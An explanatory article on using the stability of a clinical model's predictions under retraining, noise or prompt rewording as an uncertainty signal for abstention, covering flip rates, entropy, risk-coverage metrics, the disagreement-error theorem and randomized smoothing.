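# Prediction Stability as an Uncertainty Signal for Abstention in Clinical Models

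## What is an unstable prediction, and what does it mean for a clinical model to abstain?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns a patient's details into an estimate, usually the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Doctors use the estimate to help decide who gets a scan, a drug or a hospital bed. A prediction is stable if it stays nearly the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the random number that starts the model's training, the sample of past patients used to train it, the brightness of a scan or the wording of a question. Some researchers propose using instability as a practical measure of uncertainty. The model would withhold its unstable predictions, and a clinician would decide those cases without the model's help.

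For example, under *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, doctors offer a statin, a common cholesterol-lowering drug, to people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 10% or more. In *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020) tested how much a patient's predicted risk depends on which people the model was fitted to. They drew 1,000 random samples of equal size from British health records, fitted the same kind of model to each, and scored one separate group of patients with all 1,000 models. Some patients in that group had a risk between 14 and 15% according to a model fitted to the whole pool of well over a million people. When each sample held about 1,400 patients, 27% of the models put such a patient below 10%. The share fell to 2.5% with samples of 10,000 and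 to under 0.01% with samples of 100,000. No cardiovascular model in use was fitted to as few as 1,400 people, as Pate and colleagues point out, but developers working on diseases with poorer records may not have many more.

Suppose the patient's doctor uses one of the models that returned 8%. Based on that figure alone, the doctor would not offer a statin. But if the doctor also knew that most models built the same way put this patient's risk above 10%, they would have reason to repeat the blood pressure and cholesterol measurements, or to give more weight to the patient's wishes. This is consistent with NICE guidance, which tells doctors not to rule out a statin just because the score is under 10% if the patient has an informed preference for the drug or the score may be too low. NICE's *Quality statement 3* (2015) gives similar advice for groups whose risk the scores may underestimate,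 such as people treated for HIV. It says doctors should consider risk factors that the score leaves out when these patients are near the threshold.

### Scores, thresholds and confidence

The 10% line is a decision threshold, the predicted risk at which the recommended action changes. It turns a risk score, which is a probability, into a classifier, which returns one of a few categories (treat or do not treat, benign or malignant). The choice of threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be and on the model that produces the estimates. In the United States, the American Heart Association (AHA, 2026) gives reasons for starting lipid-lowering drugs at a ten-year risk of 3% or above. Its newer equations return estimates about 40 to 50% lower than the older ones, so the old threshold would no longer select the same people.

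In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five kinds of model to the same six facts about 6,087 patients to predict deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. They used a risk threshold of 2%, because a missed clot can kill. Patient 195 had a predicted risk of 2.8% from ridge regression (a form of logistic regression that damps the effect of each predictor), 1.2% from a neural network and 1.1% from ordinary logistic regression. Overall, the three models were equally good at ranking patients with clots above patients without. The ridge figure for patient 195 mostly reflects how that technique handles low risks in general, rather than instability, because the ridge model had a specificity of zero, meaning that it placed every patient without a clot above 2%. Switching techniques is too broad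 a change to count as a perturbation, which is a small deliberate change to the input, the prompt, the model's internal randomness or its training that should leave the correct answer as it was.

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer in a single run. Patient 195's predicted clot risk of 1.1% therefore means 98.9% confidence that there is no clot, but that risk is less than one percentage point from the threshold. When the threshold is far from 50%, a small change in predicted risk can reverse a decision even if the model's confidence is high.

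Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of a hundred patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should turn out to have the disease. Because calibration is a property of groups, the neural network and the ordinary logistic regression in the thrombosis study could both be well calibrated and still sort patients near the threshold differently. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, similarly distinguish four levels of stability: a model's average prediction, its whole distribution of predictions, its predictions for subgroups and its prediction for one individual. In a simulation, they built 1,000 models, each from 100 people. The average predicted risk was between 42 and 58% in 95% of the models, but the estimates for one simulated patient with a true risk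 of about 50% ran from 14 to 85%.

### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the model

Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and no model fitted to those records can predict which of them will die. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is about the model itself, and it arises because many different models fit the developer's limited data about equally well. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

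Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, show how far apart the two can be. They used records of 40,830 people who had had heart attacks, 7% of whom died within 30 days. A model with eight predictors explained about 21% of the variation in who died and left 79% unexplained. It was nonetheless very stable. The team refitted it to 500 bootstrap samples, which are datasets of the original size drawn at random from the original patients with repeats allowed, and a patient with an estimated risk of 20% received figures between 15 and 25%. When they began instead with a subset of 500 patients, an estimate of 20% could become anything from about 0 to 80%. (The unexplained 79% is irreducible only for a model confined to those eight predictors. Another blood test might shrink it.)

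Retraining a model many times thus probes epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Even if a stable estimate of 50% is exactly right, a doctor who predicts either outcome will be wrong half the time.

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) also distinguish confidence from stability in *Second opinion needed*. They fitted a model of heart disease to 1,000 bootstrap samples and compared the predictions for two patients. The first patient had an estimated risk of 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the refitted models, and the second had 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3. The second prediction is more confident but varies more, and Kompa and colleagues would seek more information about that patient before deciding. However, if the decision threshold were 50% and the scores were normally distributed, about a quarter of the refitted models would put the first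 patient below the threshold, and only about a sixth would put the second there, because the first patient's estimated risk is closer to it. The first patient would therefore have the higher flip rate, which is the share of perturbed runs in which the decision differs from the original one. Miller and Blume (2026) also found that varied predictions can lead to the same decision, using heart-attack data in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. Their neural networks disagreed most about high-risk patients, but the decision often stayed the same because those patients' predicted risks were so far above the 7% threshold.

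### What can be perturbed, and why the signal is operational

Developers can retrain a model on a redrawn sample of patients or with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Several networks trained separately in this way form a deep ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single trained network and switches off randomly chosen units inside it on each run. Test-time augmentation alters the input, for instance by brightening or slightly rotating a scan, and compares or averages the outputs. With a language model, developers can reword the prompt, or they can measure sample consistency by asking the same question several times and checking how well the answers agree.

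Miller and Blume found that changing the random seed did not change the predictions of a logistic regression fitted with a standard solver. For a two-layer neural network trained on 500 simulated patients, the middle 95% of risk estimates spanned about 14 percentage points for patients near the threshold when only the seed changed.

Stability is an operational signal because anyone who can rerun the model can observe it. Bayesian methods, which are more theoretical, treat the model's parameters as unknown and average the predictions over all plausible settings, weighted by how probable the data make each one. Nobody can compute that average exactly for neural networks, and Kompa and colleagues warn that one popular family of approximations tends to understate the uncertainty. Rerunning a model avoids this calculation, and perturbing the input or prompt does not even require access to the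 model's internals, so a hospital could try it on a closed commercial product. Dropout does require control over the network, and retraining requires the original data and considerable computing time.

The method is simple, but it offers no guarantee. Miller and Blume describe their measures as empirical and descriptive, and a rerun does not compare the prediction with the patient's outcome.

### Abstention and deferral

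Abstention means that the model gives no prediction for a case. Deferral is abstention in which the case goes to a clinician. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, writes the rule with a model *f*, a function *g* that scores how doubtful the prediction for patient *x* is, and a cut-off τ:

output = *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) ≤ τ, and no prediction otherwise.

Either the flip rate or a confidence-based score can serve as *g*. *SweetDeep* (2025), a wearable system for diabetes screening, uses confidence and returns "Don't Know" when the predicted probability is between 42 and 58%. The developers chose that band to withhold predictions for at most 10% of patients during cross-validation. Excluding 27 uncertain patients, who still need a blood test, raised accuracy among the rest, but the developers do not count this as a gain in the model's ability because the system also classified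 fewer people correctly in total.

Kompa and colleagues argue that medical models should be able to say "I don't know". A physician can ask a colleague about an unusual case, but a model that always answers doesn't show staff when to seek a second opinion. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. If a model flagged the patients whose predictions were least certain, staff could order further tests or take a second look, and over time they would learn when to accept the model's output. The screen could still show the estimate beside the warning. Kompa and colleagues also expect good uncertainty estimates to help with dataset shift, such as when a hospital adopts a model developed on another hospital's patients.

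This is a proposal, not a trial result. It works only if the doubt score identifies wrong predictions and clinicians do better than the model on those cases. A capable model is also not automatically good at abstaining. In a test reported in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), researchers altered medical questions so that information was missing and asked human annotators whether abstaining was the right response. When the language model abstained, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, but it abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should.

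### Coverage, selective risk and AURC

Coverage is the share of cases on which the model does not abstain. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it more generally as the expected loss on accepted cases divided by the coverage. A stricter cut-off usually lowers the selective risk, but the model then answers for fewer patients.

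The table illustrates the arithmetic with ten invented patients, ranked from the most to the least stable prediction. Each row gives the result if the model answers for that patient and everyone above.

| Patient | Flip rate | Decision | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.01 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.02 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
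| 4 | 0.05 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.08 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.12 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.19 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.27 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.36 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Without abstention, the error rate is 30%. If the model abstains on the last three patients, coverage falls to 70% and selective risk to 14%, but the model also withholds a correct prediction for patient 9. The prediction for patient 3 is in effect a stable error, meaning that it is wrong and does not change under perturbation. A cut-off strict enough to exclude it would also exclude the correct predictions for patients 4 to 7.

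The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) summarizes the quality of the ranking in one number, with lower values better. Averaging the last column gives a simple estimate of about 0.19. A perfect ranking, with all three errors at the bottom, would score 0.06, and a random one would score 0.30 on average. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends AURC as the main metric, partly because coverage directly shows how much extra work abstaining creates. In a hospital, each rejected case takes up a clinician's time.

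AURC is known to give too much weight to errors among the first cases accepted. If the error in third place moves to first, and patients 1 and 2 each move down one place, AURC rises from 0.19 to 0.34, which is worse than random, although nothing changes at any coverage of 30% or more. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes a replacement, AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases instead of accepted cases. Averaged in the same way, AUGRC rises only from 0.12 to 0.14.

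Flip rates also cause difficulty because they produce many ties. After twenty reruns, half the patients may have a flip rate of exactly zero, so it cannot rank them against each other. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one existing implementation of AURC steps through tied cases one at a time, which adds considerable noise to the result. The tied patients form a single step on the curve because a cut-off on the flip rate either accepts all of them or abstains on everyone.

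## How is the stability of one patient's prediction measured?

To measure the stability of one patient's prediction, a developer chooses a perturbation that should leave the correct answer unchanged, runs the model *K* times under it, and summarizes how much the *K* outputs differ. Riley and Collins describe the procedure for models fitted to tables of patient records. The developer records the original model's prediction for each patient in the development data, then draws a bootstrap sample with the same number of patients. (A smaller sample would exaggerate the instability.) The developer fits a new model to that sample, uses it to predict the risk of all the original patients, and repeats these steps until each patient has at least 200 new predictions alongside the original.

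Every refit must repeat the steps that produced the original model, including selecting predictors and tuning settings. If the developer set aside a random part of the data to recalibrate the model, each refit needs its own random split. Riley and Collins accept a compromise for steps that are hard to automate, such as choosing the shape of the curve that relates age to risk. But leaving out a step that depended on the data will usually make the model look more stable than it is.

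Test-time augmentation, Monte Carlo dropout and reworded prompts need no refitting, because the trained model stays the same.

### Spread in the predicted risk

Suppose the original model gives an invented patient a risk of 8%, the decision threshold is 10%, and ten perturbed runs return 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 11, 12 and 15%. Write *p*₀ for the original prediction, *p*ₖ for the prediction in run *k*, and *p̄* for the mean of the ten runs, which is 8.8%. The most familiar measure of spread is the standard deviation:

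SD = √[ Σ(*p*ₖ − *p̄*)² / (*K* − 1) ]

The standard deviation here is about 3.0 percentage points. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models that screen retinal photographs, uses the standard deviation as the doubt score for augmentation, dropout and ensembles.

Riley and Collins instead average the distance from the original prediction, Σ|*p*ₖ − *p*₀| / *K*, which comes to 2.2 points for this patient. They call this the mean absolute prediction error, although it compares the reruns with the original model, not with the truth. The standard deviation can miss a shift away from the original prediction. If all ten reruns had returned 14%, the standard deviation would be zero, but the average distance from the original 8% would be six points.

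Miller and Blume use the empirical prediction interval width, the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the reruns:

Width = *Q*₀.₉₇₅ − *Q*₀.₀₂₅

For the ten runs above, it is about nine points, but with so few runs it depends almost entirely on the lowest and highest values. Miller and Blume use 100 runs. Riley and Collins call the range between the same two percentiles a stability interval. They avoid the term "confidence interval" because it would suggest that the patient's true risk probably lies inside. If the models all share a bias, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true risk.

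### Changes in the decision

None of these measures takes the threshold into account. The flip rate does. If *d*₀ is the original decision and *d*ₖ the decision in run *k*, then

Flip rate = (number of runs with *d*ₖ ≠ *d*₀) / *K*

Three of the ten runs put the patient at or above 10% and the original did not, so the flip rate is 0.30. Riley and Collins call this rate the classification instability index when the perturbation is bootstrap retraining. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani et al., 2026) applies the same formula to language models that extract facts from medical records, where each of the three perturbed runs uses a different rewording of the prompt.

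Miller and Blume's empirical decision flip rate is a pairwise measure. It ignores the original prediction and gives the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. With *K*₀ runs below the threshold and *K*₁ at or above it,

Pairwise flip rate = 2*K*₀*K*₁ / [*K*(*K* − 1)]

Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs disagree, so the pairwise disagreement rate is 21/45, or 0.47. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2023) reports the complement, called self-consistency, which is 0.53 for this patient.

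Only the flip rate depends on what the original model predicted. If that model had returned 11%, seven of the ten reruns would contradict it and the flip rate would be 0.70, but the pairwise rate would still be 0.47. Cooper and colleagues stress that their pairwise measure describes the process that produces models, not any single model. A doctor looking at one model's recommendation would learn more from the flip rate. In practice, the two rates may rank patients similarly. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared their flip rate with a pairwise score on 50 examples and found a strong correlation.

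A cut-off chosen for one rate cannot be applied to the other. With many runs, the pairwise rate peaks at about 0.5, when the runs split evenly, and a pairwise rate of 0.30 means that only about 18% of the runs are in the minority.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also use a yes-or-no version that marks a case as unstable if any rewording changes the answer. The result depends heavily on the number of runs. If each independent run has a 10% chance of changing the decision, the patient has a 27% chance of being marked unstable after three runs and 88% after twenty.

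### Disagreement among written answers

A language model may give many different answers to an open question, and two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a method called discrete semantic entropy. A developer asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how evenly they spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. With *q*ⱼ as the share of answers in group *j*,

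Entropy = −Σ *q*ⱼ log₂ *q*ⱼ

Entropy is measured in bits and is zero if all the answers agree. Suppose seven of ten answers name pneumonia, two name a blood clot in the lung and one names heart failure. The entropy is 1.16 bits. If all three dissenting answers had named the clot, it would be 0.88 bits. The flip rate against an original answer of pneumonia is 0.30 in both cases, so entropy adds information about how scattered the disagreement is. It does not measure how much the disagreement matters to the patient, because three different answers raise the entropy by the same amount whether they lead to the same treatment or to different ones.

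### Disagreement among ensemble members

For an ensemble that returns probabilities, entropy can separate two situations that look identical on average. The entropy of a single yes-or-no prediction *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is highest, at 1 bit, when *p* is 0.5. The total entropy of the ensemble is *H*(*p̄*), the entropy of the averaged prediction. Subtracting the average entropy of the *M* members gives the mutual information:

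Mutual information = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ)

The table applies this to three invented ensembles of four members. The last column uses a decision threshold of 50%.

| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information | Pairwise flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
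| 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

All three ensembles have a mean of 0.5 and the maximum total entropy, so total entropy does not measure stability. The first ensemble is perfectly stable. In the second, each member is confident, but two predict the opposite of the other two, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The third has almost no mutual information, yet its decisions are as divided as those of the second. A developer who cares about changed decisions would therefore miss patients with ensembles like the third by relying on mutual information alone.

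Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the same weakness for models with several classes, where members can make different but low-confidence predictions and still produce a low score. Researchers often label the mean member entropy aleatoric and the mutual information epistemic, but Gillis and Trappenberg treat that split as a modeling convention. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) goes further and argues that mutual information measures conflict between members more than ignorance. If four members all return 0.5, the mutual information is zero, whether the patient's true risk is 50% or none of the members was trained on a similar patient.

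### How many runs are enough?

A flip rate from a few runs is a rough estimate. Let π be the true flip probability, the share of flips that an endless series of runs would give. The chance of seeing no flips in *K* independent runs is (1 − π)ᴷ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for π gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

π_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/*K*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for small trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and the same arithmetic applies to reruns of a model.

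| Runs without a flip | 95% upper limit on the true flip probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/*K* is a good approximation, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three.

A decision that stays the same across three rewordings could still be one that would change more than half the time. A patient whose decision flips in 20% of runs has a 51% chance of showing no flips in three runs, but only about a 1% chance of showing none in twenty. Estimates are just as imprecise when some flips are observed. Three flips in ten runs give a two-sided 95% interval for the flip rate of about 7% to 65%, and 30 flips in 100 runs narrow it to 21% to 40%.

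The limits assume that the runs are independent draws from the same set of possible perturbations. If one language model writes three rewordings in the same style, they may be close to a single perturbation repeated three times, and the true uncertainty is then larger than the table shows.

Measures that use the predicted probabilities capture more information from each run, because they reflect how far the prediction moved as well as whether it crossed the threshold. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated from ten runs has a standard error of about a quarter of its value.

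The usual estimate of entropy from a small sample also tends to be too low, because the sample misses the rarer answers. The flip rate does not have this bias. McCabe and colleagues compared entropy estimates from ten answers, the number most studies use, with a reference value from 100. They corrected the ten-answer estimates with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Answers that appear only once suggest that others remain unseen. On biomedical questions, the correction cut the mean squared error by more than half for all five language models they tested. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another estimator for equally small samples.

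### The score depends on the type and size of the perturbation

A patient's stability score depends on the perturbation used, because each perturbation tests a different source of variation. Results for Miller and Blume's simulated patients with a true risk between 40 and 50% show how much the score can differ. All the models in the table were trained on 500 patients.

| Model | Width with redrawn training data | Width with new seeds only |
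|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 26 points | 0 points |
| Logistic regression, stochastic solver | 24 points | 8 points |
| Two-layer neural network | 49 points | 14 points |

A developer who changed only the seed would conclude that the first model was perfectly stable, although training it on a different sample of patients could move its predictions by 26 points. Miller and Blume describe the seed and the training sample as having effects of similar size in neural networks. But in this group of patients, the seed alone produced little more than a quarter of the spread.

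The score also depends on the size of the perturbation. A ninety-degree rotation may change most decisions even if a one-degree rotation changes none. With Monte Carlo dropout, the share of units switched off affects the size of the score, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, and developers often set that share to prevent overfitting rather than to measure stability. Language models have a temperature setting that controls how random their answers are. McCabe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 to measure disagreement and at 0.1 to get the model's best answer. Kolbeinsson and colleagues say that their flip rates depend on the rewordings they chose and may not reflect the templates that vendors and hospitals write.

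A flip rate of 0.10 is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the perturbation, its strength and the number of runs. A cut-off for abstention applies only to that combination.

A developer can choose the strength by imitating variation that occurs in practice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in biomedical images, describes test-time augmentation as simulating how the image was acquired. (It is unrelated to the retinal benchmark of the same name.) On that view, a developer would vary brightness about as much as it varies between scanners, and rotate the image about as much as patients move.

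### Does the perturbation preserve the correct answer?

If a perturbation changes the correct answer, the model should change its prediction. Retraining cannot change the correct answer because it leaves the patient's data unchanged, but altering the input can. Blurring a retinal photograph may erase a tiny hemorrhage, and mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side. In a clinical note, replacing "the patient denies chest pain" with "the note does not mention chest pain" turns a negative finding into a missing one.

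*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. One version added "none of the above" to the options and kept the correct answer, so a model that switched away from that answer was brittle. Another version also removed the correct option, which made "none of the above" the right choice. That version tests whether a model detects the change, so counting flips as instability would penalize the models that do. Counting flips on the deliberately incomplete questions in *Knowing When to Abstain* would cause the same problem.

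The most direct way to check whether a perturbation is too strong is to have clinicians answer a sample of original and altered cases without seeing the model's output. Some of them should also read unaltered cases twice, because clinicians do not always give the same answer on a second reading. If the alterations change their answers more often than a second reading does, the perturbation is too strong.

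An easier check is to see whether the model's overall performance falls on altered inputs. Jebeli and colleagues averaged predictions over twenty altered views of each retinal photograph and measured the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. For macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, the AUROC of a network pretrained on retinal images fell from 0.883 to 0.810, while that of a general-purpose network fell only from 0.911 to 0.903. The disease was therefore probably still visible in the altered photographs, but the alterations considerably worsened the retinal network's performance. A fall in performance is a reason to inspect the images, but it doesn't by itself show whether the perturbation or the model caused it.

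### What the reruns cost

Some methods require a lot of computation once, during development, and others add computation to every prediction. The numbers of runs below are typical of the studies in this section.

| Method | Cost during development | Cost for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap retraining | 200 or more refits | One prediction from each saved model |
| Deep ensemble | About 5 full trainings | About 5 runs |
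| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network already uses dropout | Up to 50 runs |
| Test-time augmentation | Choosing and checking the alterations | About 20 runs |
| Reworded prompts | Writing and checking the rewordings | 3 extra runs |
| Sample consistency | None | About 10 runs, plus grouping the answers |

Refitting a logistic regression two hundred times is usually quick, but refitting a large neural network that many times may be infeasible. Miller and Blume list computing demand as a limitation of their method. The bootstrap also produces scores only for patients in the development data. To score a new patient, the hospital would have to keep all the refitted models and run each one.

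A deep ensemble of *M* networks takes *M* times the computing, memory and storage of one. Gillis and Trappenberg note that five is common because further members add little to the quality of the averaged prediction. Five members are too few for a precise flip rate, since its upper limit is 45% even when all five agree. Jebeli and colleagues reduced the resources needed by training five small final layers on top of one shared network. But these members all use the same representation of the image, so they cannot reveal errors that arise in it. Dropout needs even fewer resources, but its runs are all variations on one trained network and, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, tend to understate epistemic uncertainty.

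Comparing a language model's answers can take as much computation as generating them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking whether each answer in a pair implies the other can take up to 90 more judgments, often by another language model. If the answers come from a fixed list, such as "yes" and "no", counting how often each one occurs is enough.

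## Why would an unstable prediction be more likely to be wrong?

Rerunning a model is worthwhile only if unstable predictions are wrong more often than stable ones. This link is intuitively plausible, and a theorem addresses it, but the theorem's condition excludes the errors that reruns cannot detect.

### Patients near the decision boundary

A risk score's decision boundary is the set of patients whose predicted risk equals the threshold. A perturbation slightly moves either the boundary or the patient, so predictions flip most easily for patients near the boundary. If the threshold is 50%, the model is also wrong most often about these patients. A model that predicts disease in 100 patients with a true risk of 52% is wrong about 48 of them, compared with only five if their true risk is 95%.

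Most clinical thresholds are lower than 50%, and then the number of errors no longer peaks at the boundary. However, the expected harm does. Cooper and colleagues give the standard relation between a threshold and the costs of the two kinds of error:

Threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

A threshold of 10% therefore implies that a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm does one unit of harm, the expected harm of the better decision is 0.18 units for a patient with a 2% risk, 0.9 units at 10% and 0.5 units at 50%. So the expected harm is still highest for patients near the threshold.

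Rabanser demonstrates the boundary argument with two simulated groups of 1,000 points. When the groups were far apart, a linear classifier separated them and its predictions were steady throughout training. As Rabanser moved the groups closer together, the classifier remained confident about most points, but its boundary shifted abruptly between training steps and points in the overlap kept changing class. Rabanser's doubt score adds up such changes across *T* saved versions of the model:

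*g*(*x*) = Σ (*t*/*T*)ᵏ *a*ₜ

Here *a*ₜ is 1 if version *t* disagrees with the final model about the case and 0 if it agrees. When *k* is above zero, later disagreements count for more, because models tend to learn easy cases early. Many developers save these versions anyway, so the score needs no extra training.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

Models that fit the training data equally well can still differ about patients whom the data barely cover. For a straight line fitted to *n* patients, the standard error of the fitted value at age *x* is

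SE(*x*) = σ √[ 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² ]

where σ is the scatter of patients around the line and *x̄* is their mean age. If 100 patients are spread evenly between 40 and 70, refitted lines vary about four times as much at age 90 as at age 55. The formula assumes that the relationship really is a straight line. If risk rises steeply after 80, every refitted line will be too low at 90, and the spread will not show by how much.

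Neural networks can fit the same data in many different ways. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) trained networks that differed only in their random seed. On a set of 800 loan applicants, at least two of 24 networks disagreed on 57% of the test cases. On six other datasets, the share was between 4 and 10%. The loan networks were similarly accurate, but on average they shared fewer than two of the five inputs that most influenced a prediction.

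### When disagreement equals error

If two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. When the reruns split evenly on a patient, a randomly chosen run therefore has a 50% chance of error, whatever the correct answer is. When the runs all agree, their agreement alone does not establish the chance of error, because they can all be wrong.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, nevertheless found that the rate at which two networks disagree can closely match their error rate. They trained 100 neural networks to classify images, using 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the networks differed only in their initial random weights, their average error was 33.7%, and two networks disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When the networks were also trained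 on different images, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. In principle, two networks with an error of 33.7% could disagree on anywhere from none to about two thirds of the images.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over retrainings, if the ensemble is calibrated in a particular sense. Suppose a share *q* of all possible retrained models call a patient ill. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all patients with the same *q*, a share *q* really are ill. Two randomly chosen models disagree about such a patient if one answers "ill" and the other "healthy", which can happen in two ways:

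Disagreement = *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

To find the error rate, split the same group by the truth. A share *q* are ill, and a random model wrongly calls them healthy with probability 1 − *q*. The remaining 1 − *q* are healthy, and a random model wrongly calls them ill with probability *q*:

Error = *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

The two rates are equal at every value of *q*, so they are also equal over all patients.

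For example, take 100 patients whom 80% of the models call ill. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 are ill and 20 are healthy. A random model misclassifies on average 16 of the ill patients and 16 of the healthy ones, so its error rate is 32%. Two random models also disagree 32% of the time. For individual patients, however, the two rates differ. The error rate is 20% for an ill patient in this group and 80% for a healthy one, while the disagreement is 32% for both. The theorem therefore supports using disagreement to estimate how often a model is wrong about a group of similar patients, but not to identify which of them it has misclassified.

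### How strong is the condition?

If every model predicts that a patient is ill, then *q* is 1, and calibration requires every such patient to be ill. The theorem therefore assumes that there are no stable errors. Once the cut-off is strict enough, a model that abstains on unstable cases can make only stable errors.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the calibration condition is so strong that the result follows almost immediately. Expected disagreement is the error rate the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities, and calibration means that they are. Kirsch and Gal also call the method circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the correct answers, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think calibration may be a safe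 assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as disagreement increased, even on CIFAR-10's own test images, and it was worse still on a dataset that included photographs from another source. However, the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement. For abstention, this rise matters more than the exact equality, because a cut-off only requires that riskier cases receive higher scores. Kirsch and Gal regard the pattern as real but say that the proposed calibration measures do not explain it.

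Clinical risk models can also violate the condition even when their predicted risks are well calibrated. Suppose a model built on a very large dataset correctly gives 1,000 patients a risk of 30%, and the threshold is 50%. Every refitted model classifies all of them as healthy, so the disagreement is zero, but 300 of them become ill, which means the votes are not calibrated. Jiang and colleagues note that their theorem also covers a single calibrated model, if "disagreement" means the chance that two random draws from its predicted probabilities differ. Here that chance is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, but it is calculated from the predicted risk in one run and doesn't measure stability.

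### What randomized smoothing guarantees

Randomized smoothing turns stability under added noise into a formal guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a version designed to defend image classifiers against attackers who make small, deliberate changes to an image. The method makes *n* copies of the image, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. It returns the most common answer if a statistical test shows that its lead over the second most common is unlikely to be due to chance, and otherwise abstains. With 100 copies, two possible answers and a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, the most common answer must appear at least 67 times.

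The votes also show how far the image is from a change of answer. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance *d*, the flip rate under noise is Φ(−*d*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case. Whatever the shape of the real boundary, if the winning answer has probability *p* under noise and there are two classes, no change smaller than

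*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. With σ = 0.5, the radius *R* is 0.64 for a winning probability of 90% and 1.16 for 99%. (It is measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 100 pixels by about a tenth of the full range.) Because the true probability is unknown, the method uses a lower confidence limit estimated from many noisy copies, typically 100,000.

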